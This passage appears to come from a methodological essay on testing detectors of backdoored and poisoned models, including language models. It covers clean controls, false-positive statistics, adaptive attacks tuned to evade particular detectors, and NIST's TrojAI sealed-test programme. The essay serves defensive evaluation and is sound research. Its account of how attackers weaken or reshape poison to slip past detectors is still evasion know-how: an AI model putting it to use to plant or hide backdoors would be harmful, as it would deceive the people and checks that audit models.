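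The remedy is to fine-tune a clean copy in the same way on unpoisoned data. In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues compared their backdoored language models with such controls. On three standard benchmarks, the average difference was close to zero. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, the backdoored models scored from about 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher, so these backdoors also affected behaviour unrelated to the trigger.

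A detector could pick up such side effects without finding anything specific to backdoors. Hughes and colleagues report that they struggled to recover the triggers consistently but could easily tell that something about the models was odd. They argue that backdoors with obvious side effects would fail an ordinary audit, so the ones worth defending against leave normal behaviour intact. A good test set should include backdoored models that match their clean controls on ordinary benchmarks.

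*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) went further and repeated the whole training process, from pretraining on, without the poison. The clean models never produced the attacker's behaviour in any of the tests. The paper used only one clean run per model size. That is enough to show that the poison caused the behaviour, but setting a detector's threshold would require several clean runs per size to measure how much clean models vary.

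The object-detection study has more clean models, 18 for each combination of dataset and architecture, with randomly chosen learning rates, batch sizes and starting weights. For the backdoored models, Wang and colleagues instead describe choosing the trigger and poison rate at random. Clean and backdoored models should vary in the same ordinary training settings, so that a detector can't use those settings to tell them apart.

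As with malware, the clean and poisoned examples need to come from the same period, whether they are texts or models. Otherwise a detector may only be separating old human text from new machine text, or models trained with older methods from models trained with newer ones.

### Clean models with natural flaws

Testing on clean models that are too well behaved makes a detector look better than it is. Hughes and colleagues point out that a phrase such as "Respond Spanish:" changes a model's behaviour much as a trigger does, although nobody planted it for a malicious purpose. They also tried thousands of tokens on their backdoored models to see which made the models answer harmful requests. The planted trigger usually worked well, but so did many other tokens.

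In a sentiment classification task in *CSO-LLM* (2026), the researchers searched for sets of three tokens that pushed a language model towards one class. They scored each set, with values near −1 being the most suspicious. The most extreme scores were nearly equal, at −0.999 for a backdoored model and −0.9967 for a clean one. Ordinary positive words such as "beautifully" also pushed the backdoored model towards the positive class, which made the trigger harder to pick out.

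Image models have the same problem. Yang and colleagues explain that a class with very distinctive natural features can look like the target of a backdoor, which causes false alarms on clean models. In a backdoored model, such a class can also hide the real target, because the target no longer stands out.

The clean models in a test should therefore include some with known natural shortcuts, such as a very distinctive class, unbalanced training data or a tendency to rely heavily on certain ordinary words. The results should report alarms on these models separately. It may be useful for a user to learn that a tennis ball can fool a model, but the alarm isn't evidence that anyone attacked it.

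For run-time detectors, the equivalent is an innocent input that resembles a triggered one. Souly and colleagues checked their backdoored models with phrases similar to the trigger, and the same inputs would make a good test of false alarms. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) includes backdoors whose triggers are everyday words. One of them, "given", occurs in 23% of the clean coding instructions used for training. A detector that flagged every input containing such a word would raise too many false alarms to be usable.

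### Several sources of clean data

False positive rates can differ a lot from one collection of clean models to another. The table shows the share of clean models that each of four detectors flagged in Yang and colleagues' tests. PT-RED searches for the smallest change that moves images from one class to another.

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Traffic signs | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 28% | 38% | 90% |
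| PT-RED | 38% | 58% | 0% |
| MMBD | 14% | 24% | 22% |
| MMBD-CSO | 4% | 14% | 12% |

A test on TinyImageNet alone would have shown no false alarms for PT-RED and made Neural Cleanse look useless. The network architecture also differed between the datasets, so the images may not be the only cause. With ten clean models per dataset, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the differences for these two detectors are too large to ignore. A test should use clean items from at least two or three independent sources and report the false positive rate for each, because a pooled figure would hide a source on which the detector fails.

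The clean items used to set a threshold must also be separate from those used to measure false alarms. In the study of diffusion language models, the researchers set the threshold on 50 clean prompts, aiming for a 5% false positive rate, and measured false alarms on 50 others. Wang and colleagues instead chose each detector's threshold to maximize its accuracy on the test models, which makes their main results optimistic. They also checked a threshold based only on clean models.

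Small clean sets can't support claims of very low false positive rates. With 50 clean prompts, one false alarm is a rate of 2%. DistScan flagged none of the 18 clean models in 11 of its 12 settings, but even with a threshold fixed in advance, zero out of 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to 15% at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% takes about 300 clean models with no false alarms, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000.

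## Testing against attackers who know the detector

A split by date tests a detector mostly against attacks whose inventors weren't trying to evade it. A real attacker might read the detector's paper, download its code and keep changing the poison until the detector misses it.

Testing a detector against attackers who know it requires adaptive attacks in the strict sense, meaning attacks designed to evade that particular detector. Researchers often use "adaptive" more loosely, for any attack meant to evade detectors in general.

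### Deciding what the attackers know

Testers should fix the attackers' knowledge in advance. Four levels cover most cases, and each needs its own result.

| Level | What the attackers receive | What it means if they fail |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The task and the type of model, but no information about the detector | The detector resists attackers who ignore it, as in a test on future attacks |
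| Method | A full description, such as the published paper | Understanding the detector's assumption wasn't enough to get around it |
| Method and settings | The code, threshold and other settings as well | The detector doesn't depend on keeping its settings secret |
| Full access | Also the detector's trained weights and any reference data it uses | The detector doesn't depend on secrecy at all |

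Some detectors, such as the robust version of MNTD, make random choices after the attacker has acted. Attackers with full access should know how the detector makes those choices, but not what it will choose.

How much an attacker knows about the detector is separate from how much control they have over the model's training. Someone who can only post pictures online may know the detector in detail, while a company that trains the whole model may never have heard of it.

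### Running the test

The designers don't change the detector while the attackers are working. If the designers afterward fix a weakness the attackers found, the attackers need to attack the revised detector too.

A claim that nobody could break a detector means little without a record of how hard the attackers tried, so they need a stated budget. A hypothetical budget is two people working for 20 days with 500 hours of graphics-card time, their own copy of the detector, and at most 250 poisoned images. The attackers also need a stopping rule, because otherwise the detector's designer could end the test after one failed attempt. They might stop when the budget runs out, or earlier if they find an attack that works on at least 80% of triggered inputs and is caught less than 10% of the time.

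Attackers who try hundreds of variants may also find one that evades the detector by luck. The final score should therefore come from poisoned datasets or models that the attackers didn't use while developing the attack.

The attackers should be people other than the detector's designers. It also helps to give them the same budget to attack an older detector that others have already evaded. If they can't evade that one either, their failure against the new one may only show that they lacked skill or time.

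Every attack also has to work when no detector is present, because poison that has no effect is easy to hide. To check this, the testers train a model on the unfiltered poisoned data, then measure the attack success rate and the accuracy on clean inputs.

Alongside the detection rate, the report should give the working days, computing time, detector queries and poisoned samples the attackers used, and any loss in attack success or clean accuracy compared with the ordinary attack. A detector that an expert needs a month to evade may still be a big improvement on one that the expert can evade in an afternoon.

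### Stronger attacks are usually easier to detect

Attackers often have to give something up to evade a detector. A model that has learned a trigger thoroughly reacts to it strongly, which makes the trigger easier to detect. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) measured this in *Pick your Poison* by varying the number of poisoned images. Their detector uses a little trusted data to repair a copy of the suspicious model, then searches for a trigger that works on the original but not on the copy.

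| Dataset and attack | Poisoned images | Attack success rate | Detection AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, BadNets with correct labels | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet, BadNets | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet, BadNets | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

The trade-off was much worse for attackers on ImageNet. With 100 poisoned images, the backdoor hardly worked, but it was about as detectable as one that worked 69% of the time on CIFAR-10. The clean-label attack in the third row shows that hiding an attack from people doesn't necessarily hide it from a detector. Compared with the attack in the first row, it needed far more poisoned images, was slightly less effective, and produced models that were easier to detect.

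Weakening an attack can make it harder to detect, and this trade-off can favour the attacker. Suppose one attack works on 99% of triggered inputs, and the detector flags 80% of the models that contain it. A weaker attack works on 69% of triggered inputs, and the detector flags 15% of its models. The chance that a model gets past the detector and then misbehaves on a given triggered input is 0.20 × 0.99, or about 20%, for the strong attack and 0.85 × 0.69, or about 59%, for the weak one. An attacker who knows the detector would choose the weaker attack, so a test has to cover a range of attack strengths.

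Lukas and Kerschbaum also considered defenders who try to repair the model. Backdoors from very few poisoned samples are hard to detect but easy to remove, and adding more poisoned samples makes them harder to remove. None of the data-poisoning attacks they tried produced a backdoor that was hard to both detect and remove. On CIFAR-10, however, detectability stopped rising noticeably once the attack success rate was close to 100%, which suggests that an attacker could keep adding poisoned samples to resist repair without becoming much easier to detect.

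Attackers with more power faced a milder trade-off between surviving repair and avoiding detection. When Lukas and Kerschbaum let an attacker control the whole training process, the backdoor still worked at least 75% of the time after repair, and the detection AUC was at most 0.66. This is consistent with the theorems of Goldwasser and colleagues, whose undetectable backdoors also require control over training.

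The trade-off also depends on the detector, because evading it weakens an attack only if it measures something the attack needs. Li and colleagues weakened five attacks on models that combine images and text, without changing the share of poisoned samples. The stronger the attack, the better the features used by their detector, TraceGuard, separated poisoned samples from clean ones. A simpler score of how well each image matches its text never found more than 13% of the poisoned samples at a false positive rate of 5%, even for attacks that worked very well.

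### Results by the assumption that failed

Adaptive attacks have repeatedly broken the assumptions behind detectors. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2020) presented an attack that evades detectors that rely on a backdoored model representing triggered and clean inputs differently. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2022) presented attacks that get past filters designed to remove poisoned samples as outliers. *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses* (Qi et al., 2023) showed that attackers can make the representations of poisoned and clean samples harder to separate by poisoning the data, without controlling training.

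Three recent papers report their own adaptive tests in enough detail to compare the assumption each test challenges with the change in detection. One is the TraceGuard paper. Another, *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026), describes a defense for text-summarization models against poison that makes summaries biased, toxic or false without any trigger. Its filter looks for training samples with an unusually strong influence on the model, and a second check examines the finished model.

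Berta, Danner and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, imagine a consumer protection authority that secretly orders a model from a training company to see whether the company plants a backdoor. The backdoor responds to what an image shows rather than to an added pattern. In one example, the model classifies pictures of fruit and vegetables as "horse". The authority knows the training data and recipe, so it trains its own clean and poisoned models and measures how far the company's model is from the clean ones. The paper scores detection with Youden's J, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing.

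| Detector | Assumption at stake | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thota and Nilizadeh, filter | Poisoned samples influence training unusually strongly | 90.4% recall | 73.8% recall |
| Thota and Nilizadeh, model check | Poisoned models react more to harmless changes in a text | Mean score 8.5 | Mean score 8.1 (alarm above 7.5) |
| Berta and colleagues, test images | Poisoned and clean models differ on ordinary images | J = 1.00 | J = 0.48 |
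| Berta and colleagues, generated images | They differ on images generated to resemble backdoor inputs | J = 0.86 | J = 0.72 |
| TraceGuard, BadCLIP++ attack | Poison leaves traces in how images and texts relate across the dataset | 100% recall | 1% recall |
| TraceGuard, Text-Guided Backdoor attack | Same as above | 100% recall | 12.7% recall |

The two detection failures in the TraceGuard rows are less alike than they look. Li and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the detector and also measured how well the modified attacks worked with no detector in place. The version of BadCLIP++ that the filter missed almost entirely had a success rate of only 8%, down from 87%, so the attacker gave up nearly all of the attack's strength to evade detection.

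The second attack did more damage, even though the filter caught more of its poison. After filtering, its success rate rose from 1.6% for the ordinary version to 16.5% for the modified one. That is about half the 31% that the ordinary version achieved in a separate run with no filter. When the attacker changed only the texts, TraceGuard still found all the poison from BadCLIP++ and from another attack, MP-Nav.

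High recall can also mislead. TraceGuard removed 91% of the poison from an ordinary attack called ToxicTextCLIP, but the attack still worked just as well. A tester who reported only recall would have counted this as a success and BadCLIP++ as the worst failure.

In the test by Berta and colleagues, the adaptive attack changed which version of the detector was best. The version that compares models on ordinary test images had correctly classified all 28 models when they had ordinary backdoors or none. On a new set of 25 clean models and 25 poisoned ones, 15 of which came from adaptive attacks, it classified 37 of the 50 correctly, while the version that uses generated images classified 43 correctly. A test on ordinary backdoors alone would have favoured the version that is easier to evade. The sets differ in other ways too, so the adaptive attacks may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

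Berta and colleagues also tested five settings for how strongly the company tried to hide the backdoor. Their main results count only attacks with a success rate of at least 25%, and they repeated the analysis with a minimum of 50% and with no minimum. Comparing the results shows whether a detector misses only attacks that rarely succeed, and other researchers could easily do the same.

### How to recognize a weak test

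In all these studies, the researchers who designed the detector also designed the attacks on it. They know its weak points better than anyone, but they have spent months making it work, and a successful attack makes their paper less impressive. Even a scrupulous designer may stop looking for attacks once a plausible one has failed.

Readers can first check which detector an attack was meant to evade. In *TED-LaST*, Mo, Cheng and colleagues (2025) present a run-time detector that follows an input through a network's layers and checks whether its path is normal for the predicted class. They tested it against two published adaptive attacks and new combinations of known evasion techniques. Its precision was above 90% and its F1 above 85% in every case. These are serious attacks, since an older detector, SCAn, found none of the poisoned samples from either published attack on CIFAR-10.

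But Mo and colleagues designed TED-LaST in response to attacks like the two published ones, which predate it, and they don't describe any of the other attacks as optimized against its scoring. The results are good evidence that TED-LaST handles known evasion techniques better than its predecessors, but little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who studies it.

The precision figure also needs correcting for prevalence, because half of the 2,000 samples in the main adaptive test were poisoned. For one of the published attacks on CIFAR-10, the reported precision of 94.0% and F1 of 93.7% imply a recall of about 93% and a false positive rate of about 6%. If only 1% of inputs carried a trigger, the same error rates would give a precision of about 14%.

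Mo and colleagues report how well their attacks worked without a detector. On traffic signs, all twelve variants had a success rate of 100%, so the evasion techniques did not make the attacks less effective. On CIFAR-10, the success rate fell as low as 70%. Accuracy on clean images also fell, from 86% with the simplest attack to about 78% with some of the others, which a model's owner might notice.

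Thota and Nilizadeh's test has more warning signs. Their tables of adaptive results don't show how much harm each attack did without the defence, so it is unclear whether the attack that lowered recall to 73.8% was still as harmful. Each attack also followed a fixed procedure instead of searching for poison the detector would miss. One raised the average score in the model check from 8.5 to 9.3, which made the poisoned models easier to detect than they were without any attempt at evasion. An attacker with a copy of the check would have noticed this and tried something else.

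The paper is also inconsistent about its methods and results. Its introduction lists four adaptive strategies and reports that the model check caught 95% to 98% of poisoned models. The methods section describes three strategies, which only partly match those four, and the results section reports that the check caught every poisoned model. Even if the results are right, the mean of 8.1 is close to the threshold of 7.5, so a better attack could evade the check. The drop in the filter's recall is more believable, since designers have no reason to exaggerate a weakness in their own detector.

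Evaluators can also check whether the attack targeted the evidence the detector relies on most. The company in the study by Berta and colleagues knew the detection method, but its attack tried to make the poisoned model resemble a clean one on ordinary images, which is what the weaker version of the detector measures. The better version relies on generated images, which the attack didn't target, so that version's J of 0.72 is probably too optimistic.

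For the mixed test, the authority's reference models also included 50 that Berta and colleagues had made with the same adaptive attack. A real authority wouldn't have examples of an attack designed to fool it. But the researchers also calibrated the detector on ordinary backdoors only, and the version with generated images still worked well. They call their attack "best-effort" and say that someone may find a better one.

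A stronger paper would describe several different attacks, explain how the attackers tuned each one against the detector, and report the worst result instead of the average. A failed defence in the results is also a good sign, because it shows that the test was hard enough to defeat a defence.

### Do real attackers have full knowledge?

One objection to testing with full access is that real attackers rarely have it. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) make a version of this argument in *SAGE*. Their detector compares each training image with a few that an expert has verified as clean or poisoned. On CIFAR-10 they used 22 verified images, two of them poisoned. Against three attacks without triggers, SAGE found on average at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images, and the attacks then succeeded at most 5% of the time.

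Han and colleagues didn't test adaptive attacks, which they leave to future work, but they give two reasons why such attacks would be difficult. An attacker needs the weights of SAGE's feature extractor to compute the similarities that the detector uses. Even with the weights, the attacker doesn't know which images the expert will verify, because the expert chooses them after the poisoning. Han and colleagues describe these limits on the attacker as part of their threat model, not as a general guarantee.

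The objection is partly right, especially for poisoned web data. Someone who plants poison online today can't study a detector that researchers will design next year. Berta and colleagues also rely on secrecy, since their authority can reuse its thresholds only while its test task remains secret, and a company that suspects an inspection can deliver a clean model.

Secrecy is a poor way to protect a detector that many people will use. Cryptographers usually follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. Designers of detectors publish their methods and often their code, so attackers can run a copy as often as they like. A secret is more useful if the defender can replace it. For example, an expert can verify different images for each dataset, but the designers can't easily replace the idea behind the detector.

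Attackers may also need much less than full knowledge of the detector. SAGE relies on the assumption that verified poisoned images resemble unverified ones. Han and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target this assumption without knowing the weights or the verified images. The attacker would only need to understand the method, which the paper describes. Han and colleagues expect such an attack to lose some effectiveness, but only a test could show how much.

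Testing against attackers with several levels of knowledge settles much of the disagreement, because users can judge which level fits their own situation. If a detector catches 90% of attacks by people who have read the paper but only 5% by people with full access, it may still be worth using. But its users would know they have to protect its weights and reference data as carefully as a password.

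## Sealed tests in successive rounds: the TrojAI programme

In most of the tests described so far, the designers of a detector also ran the test, so readers have to trust that nobody adjusted the detector after seeing the results. In a sealed test, someone else runs the detector on data that its designers never see. The largest example for backdoor detectors is TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that started in 2020. According to the final report by Reese and colleagues, the programme's test team built 19,264 models in 27 datasets, and about half of the models were backdoored. The models ranged from tiny networks to language models with 9 billion parameters.

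### How the sealed test worked

Each team packed its detector, with all the software it needed, into a single file called a container and shared it with NIST online. NIST's server copied the container to a virtual machine with no network connection and ran the detector once for each test model, until it had checked them all or run out of time. For each model, the detector had to return the probability of a backdoor. NIST did not send the test models to the teams, although that would have been simpler, because people could then have inspected them by hand, and the programme wanted automatic detectors.

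In most rounds, NIST divided the models into three sets. Teams received the training set with its labels. The test set stayed on the server, and a team could submit a detector and see its test score roughly every 12 hours. In Round 11, one team made at least 44 submissions. With that much feedback, a team can fit its detector to models it has never seen by keeping every change that improves the score. NIST therefore also kept a holdout set and ran only selected detectors on it.

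The training and test models in a round came from the same production process, so an ordinary TrojAI score mostly measures how well a detector handles new samples of known attacks. NIST warned on the leaderboard site that scores were "only indicative of trojan detector performance on the specific dataset". The programme later made the task harder by cutting the number of training models from 1,000 in Round 1 to just one clean model and one backdoored model in some later rounds.

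Early rounds ranked detectors by cross-entropy. The penalty for each model is −ln q, where q is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. The score is the average penalty, so lower is better. A detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69, and the target was half of that, about 0.345.

This measure punishes confident mistakes severely. Giving a clean model a 99.9% probability of having a backdoor incurs a penalty of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for giving it 90%. Teams therefore spent a lot of time capping and rounding their probabilities. In Round 12, one team achieved the lowest cross-entropy, 0.147, with a detector that output only 0 or 0.92. Another of its submissions was better at separating clean from backdoored models, with an AUC of 0.992 compared with 0.958, but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244. The programme eventually made AUC its main measure.

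### Running detectors on one another's rounds

Because NIST kept the containers, it could run them on models from other rounds. Reese and colleagues did this for image classification Rounds 2 (August 2020), 3 (December 2020) and 4 (February 2021). They show the cross-entropy scores as heat maps and also describe the results in text. The table summarizes those descriptions, using "Purdue–Rutgers" for the team Perspecta-PurdueRutgers and "SRI" for TrinitySRITrojAI.

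| Detectors submitted to | Team | On Round 2 models | On Round 3 models | On Round 4 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 2 | Purdue–Rutgers | Good | Carried over a little | Poor |
| Round 2 | SRI | Good | Carried over a little | Carried over a little |
| Round 3 | ARM-UCSD | Poor | Good | Poor |
| Round 3 | SRI | A little better than ARM-UCSD | A little worse than ARM-UCSD | A little better than ARM-UCSD |
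| Round 3 | Purdue–Rutgers | Good for several submissions | Good | No submission did well |
| Round 4 | SRI | Not good | Not good | Good |
| Round 4 | Purdue–Rutgers | Good for some submissions | Fair for some submissions | Good |

Many other teams did poorly even on the round they had entered.

Reese and colleagues count the growing breadth of the Purdue–Rutgers detectors as a success for the programme. This is real progress, but the added breadth covers only earlier rounds. By Round 4, the team had the labelled training models from Rounds 2 and 3, so its detectors did well on kinds of models that their designers already knew. None of the detectors in the table did well on a later round, and the best of them carried over "a little".

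The forward half of this experiment resembles a future-attack test in one important way, because the detectors were final before the new round began. Announcing Round 3 to the participants, Kulp-McDowall wrote that NIST had already run all the containers still in its shared folder on the new test set. NIST therefore scored the old detectors before anyone could adapt them.

TrojAI falls short of a future-attack test because its attacks were not strictly new. Reese and colleagues report that many early rounds used simple attacks. The changes between rounds were mostly new settings, such as different methods of adversarial training, in which a model also learns from deliberately misleading inputs with correct labels. These changes affected clean models too, so a lower score doesn't prove that the backdoors had become harder to detect. The result is still discouraging, because the detectors stopped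 working well within months even though nobody had invented a new kind of backdoor to defeat them.

The testers later tried to repeat the comparison over a longer period by running older detectors on Round 11, from September 2022. The attempt failed because the newer models used a newer version of the software library PyTorch, and the old containers couldn't load them.

### Did teams fit their detectors to the test set?

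To check for overfitting, Reese and colleagues ran the Round 4 detectors on the training, test and holdout sets. Training scores were often better than test scores. For example, the Purdue–Rutgers team's second, third and fourth submissions did very well on the training set but poorly on the test and holdout sets. The fifth submission did worse on the training set, but its test and holdout scores improved enough to beat the round.

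Test scores were not clearly better than holdout scores, so there was no sign that teams had learned the test set through repeated submissions. NIST had reached the same conclusion about the first round in *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (2020).

Other rounds are less reassuring. The report by Reese and colleagues also lists test and holdout scores for the leading detectors in nine rounds. The table shows the detector with the best test score in each round where the report gives both of its scores.

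| Round | Task | Test cross-entropy | Holdout cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Image classification | 0.303 | 0.281 |
| 2 | Image classification | 0.324 | 0.389 |
| 4 | Image classification | 0.322 | 0.323 |
| 5 | Sentiment classification | 0.252 | 0.241 |
| 6 | Sentiment classification | 0.255 | 0.296 |
| 7 | Finding names in text | 0.297 | 0.322 |
| 8 | Question answering | 0.307 | 0.436 |
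| 9 | Mixed text tasks | 0.326 | 0.391 |

Some decline is normal even if nobody fits anything to the test set, because the best of dozens of submissions usually owes part of its score to luck. But luck may not fully explain Round 8, where all four detectors with both test and holdout scores listed did clearly worse on the holdout set. The holdout models may have been harder. Testing a detector that nobody had tuned on that round would have helped to settle this, since its score should also have dropped if the models were harder.

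The testers' attempt to combine detectors shows that a good test score can mislead. For each round, they trained a second classifier on the outputs of the leading detectors, apparently using the test models. In Round 2, one such combination had a cross-entropy of 0.267 on the test set, better than any single detector, but 0.716 on the holdout set, worse than always answering 0.5. The same method worked well in Round 3, with 0.165 on the test set and 0.171 on the holdout set. Without a holdout set, the testers could not have told the two cases apart.

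### Backdoors that work less often

TrojAI's official rounds included a backdoored model only if its backdoor worked well. To test whether this selection had made the detectors look better than they were, Reese and colleagues used models that NIST had trained but left out of the rounds.

In the question-answering round of August 2023, the official models had to reach an F1 score above 0.75 on triggered questions, the measure of attack success here. The testers also ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on models with weaker backdoors. Most of these models scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on triggered questions, and none scored above 0.6, but they still answered ordinary questions well. The detectors' AUC fell by a median of less than 0.05, so they did not depend on strong backdoors.

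The April 2024 language-model round officially required every trigger to work more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors achieved a perfect AUC of 1.0. On 12 models with weaker backdoors, these detectors' results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing.

Both numbers in that comparison are uncertain, because the official test set also had only 12 models. If six of them had backdoors, catching all six would be compatible with a true detection rate as low as 61%, at 95% confidence. A larger round in October 2024 had 136 test models, this time language models trained to follow instructions, and the detectors' AUCs were below 0.6. The rounds differed in more than size, so the perfect scores in April weren't necessarily luck, but they were a poor guide to the October results.

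### Clean models that many detectors flagged

False positives were a problem throughout the programme. One suspected cause was natural trojans, the backdoor-like weaknesses that nobody planted.

Reese and colleagues looked for shared mistakes by taking each team's best detector in a round and listing the clean models that at least half of these detectors got wrong. In nine rounds, these were 4% to 14% of the clean models. In three others, there were at most two such models. Shared mistakes matter because a user who runs several detectors and follows the majority would still reject these models.

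The models on the list tended to have stronger adversarial training than other clean models. This is awkward because the test team had tried to make its models resistant to misleading inputs so that detectors wouldn't mistake ordinary weaknesses for backdoors. However, the pattern did not appear in every round, and many clean models with similar training caused detectors no problems.

Round 5 had the longest list of false alarms, with 36 of 252 clean models. Half of the 36 had been trained on the same collection of product reviews, one of 11 possible datasets. But Reese and colleagues mention in another chapter that some of the supposedly clean models in this round were poisoned, so some of the 36 alarms may have been correct.

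The testers also searched directly for natural triggers in the traffic-sign models of Round 11. They optimized small patches to make a model misclassify signs, then compared these patches with the planted triggers. The planted triggers almost always worked, but in clean models no patch of about the same size worked more than 80% of the time. In some backdoored models, the search found a patch that closely resembled the planted trigger.

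Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not seem to distort the programme's scores. The evidence is thin, because the problem was unlikely to appear in Round 11, where only one of the 108 clean models was on the list of shared false alarms. They propose measuring whether a detector's false positives increase with the strength of a model's natural weaknesses, but leave this to future work. It is therefore still unclear how many of the false alarms are due to natural trojans.

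### Strengths and limits of the design

Sealing the test worked well. Teams couldn't choose the attacks or leave out bad results, and the testers could use the stored containers to investigate new questions years later. The main limits come from the models used in the test.

One test team designed all the rounds, so a detector could do well by learning that team's habits. Reese and colleagues acknowledge that teams put a lot of effort into tuning their detectors to each round. The rounds also covered very few of the possible models. In Round 4, the settings the testers controlled allowed about 900 million different models, and their analysis covered about 300.

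Average scores also hid large differences between triggers. In Round 9, the 25 detectors good enough for a detailed analysis correctly classified only 32% of models with one type of phrase trigger, compared with about 86% of other models.

No attacker adapted backdoors to the submitted detectors. NIST's *License* page allowed staff to use the submitted containers when designing later rounds, so they could have targeted known weaknesses, but the final report describes no backdoors built to evade a particular submission. In another contest, the *Trojan Detection Challenge*, one track had participants train backdoored networks to be hard to detect.

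About half of the models were backdoored, so the scores are a poor guide to precision when backdoors are rare. Ranking detectors by AUC also left users to choose a threshold themselves.

The language-model rounds were the closest to the models that most people use today, but they were too small to support firm conclusions. The final report lists models with more than 7 billion parameters, reasoning models and AI agents among the areas the programme largely left to others.

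### A sealed test on a small budget

A much smaller test can keep the most useful parts of this design. TrojAI's simpler image models took 5 to 10 hours each to train on one A100 graphics card, so training 60 of them one after another would take 12.5 to 25 days.

1. Ask someone other than the detector's designers to build 30 clean and 30 backdoored models in private. The backdoors should come from several attack families that became public after the detector's freeze date, and some should work only part of the time. Check the labels before the test, since even NIST got some wrong.
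2. Let the designers practise on public models. Besides the official rounds, NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* includes a collection of leftover models, some with weak backdoors. NIST warns that they may be poorly trained, so they are better for practice than for scoring.
3. Accept one container per detector, with a fixed threshold, and publish its hash and date. It should read one model and return one number.
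4. Run it without a network connection and return only the scores. NIST also sent teams their logs, which helps with debugging, but a container could copy details of the test models into a log. Debugging should happen on the public models.
5. Allow only one scored run. Without repeated feedback, there is no need for a separate holdout set, and all 60 models can count towards the result. A revised detector needs new models.
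6. Run an older, well-known detector on the same models to check how hard they are.
7. Report the result for each attack family, and the uncertainty. Even with no false alarms on 30 clean models, the true false positive rate could be almost 10%, at 95% confidence.
8. Store the models and containers together with the software versions they need. When the next set of models is ready, run all the old containers on it before releasing any examples.

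## Scoring a detector over time, with and without updates

The same test results can make a detector look excellent or nearly useless, depending on which scores the testers report. Suppose the designers of a detector for backdoored models freeze it with a threshold that flags 1% of clean models, and other people then measure how many backdoored models it flags.

| Test | Detection rate | What the result supports |
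|---|---|---|
| New models with known attacks | 97% | The detector recognizes the attacks it trained on |
| Held-out attack families | 90% | It can catch an attack without training examples, at least if its designers knew about the attack |
| Future attacks, months 1–6 | 82% | It caught most backdoors from the first attacks published after the freeze |
| Future attacks, months 7–12 | 70% | It caught fewer backdoors from the next attacks |
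| Future attacks, months 13–18 | 61% | The same, with a further drop |
| Future attacks, months 19–24 | 55% | It missed almost half the backdoors from the newest attacks |
| Adaptive attack | 20% | Attackers who know the detector can get most of their backdoors past it |

A paper that reported "97% on known attacks and 90% on unseen attacks" would be accurate, but users would learn little from it about the next two years. The AUT, the average over the four later periods, is (0.76 + 0.655 + 0.58)/3 = 0.665, so the detector caught about two-thirds of the backdoored models in the future-attack test. Because the latest result was only 55%, the average doesn't justify forecasting two-thirds for the third year.

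More skilled attackers might push the detector's score below 20%. The 20% also doesn't predict how the detector will do against ordinary attackers, most of whom will not have studied it.

### The false positive rate comes first

A detection rate means little without a false positive rate, because a detector that flags every input catches every attack. Without updates, Piet and colleagues' jailbreak detector caught 98.0% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1% but 95.8% at 0.1%, so the stricter setting roughly doubled the share of jailbreaks it missed.

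Testers should choose the false positive rate before the test and set the threshold on separate clean items. They should then keep that threshold even if it starts to flag more clean items than planned, which can easily happen. When Chow and colleagues trained five malware detectors on 2014 data and ran them on data from the next four years, the false positive rates were steady on one dataset but varied a lot on the other. Testers should therefore report the false positive rate for each period next to the detection rate. In the invented example, the false positive rate stays close to 1% throughout.

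### What a pooled score hides

The future attacks in the example came from 12 families, three per period, with 100 backdoored models each.

| Period | Detection rate for each family | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Months 1–6 | 96%, 90%, 60% | 82% |
| Months 7–12 | 94%, 86%, 30% | 70% |
| Months 13–18 | 92%, 81%, 10% | 61% |
| Months 19–24 | 83%, 80%, 2% | 55% |

The detector catches at least 80% of the models from two families in every period, and most of the decline in the averages comes from the third. The averages alone make the detector look as if it gradually gets worse on every family, so a report should give the result for each family and name the worst one.

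Pooling can hide a detector's almost total failure on one attack family. Suppose the testers combine the 300 models from the last period with 3,000 models that contain known attacks, and add 3,300 clean models. The detector flags 165 of the models from the last period, 2,910 of those with known attacks, and 33 clean ones, so its F1 is 0.96. The family it almost always misses barely affects the score because it makes up only 3% of the backdoored models.

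The area under the ROC curve (AUC) has the same problem. If all families share one set of clean models, the pooled AUC is the average of the families' AUCs, weighted by the number of models in each family. With 12 families of equal size, a detector that ranks 11 perfectly and guesses on the twelfth gets a pooled AUC of 0.96.

AUC also covers thresholds that nobody would use. For example, a detector could rank every backdoored model above 90% of the clean models but below the other 10%. Its AUC would be high, at 0.90, but it would catch none of the backdoored models at a false positive rate of 1%.

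Chow and colleagues found that a pooled score hid differences between app stores in Android malware detection. They trained a neural network called RAMDA on apps from several stores, mostly Google's. Its F1 was 0.52 on a similar mixture, but 0.60 on apps from Google's store and 0.37 on apps from the others. They recommend reporting each store separately, so that readers can see the best and worst cases. Results for poisoning and backdoor detectors should likewise be reported separately for each attack family.

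### Direction and luck over time

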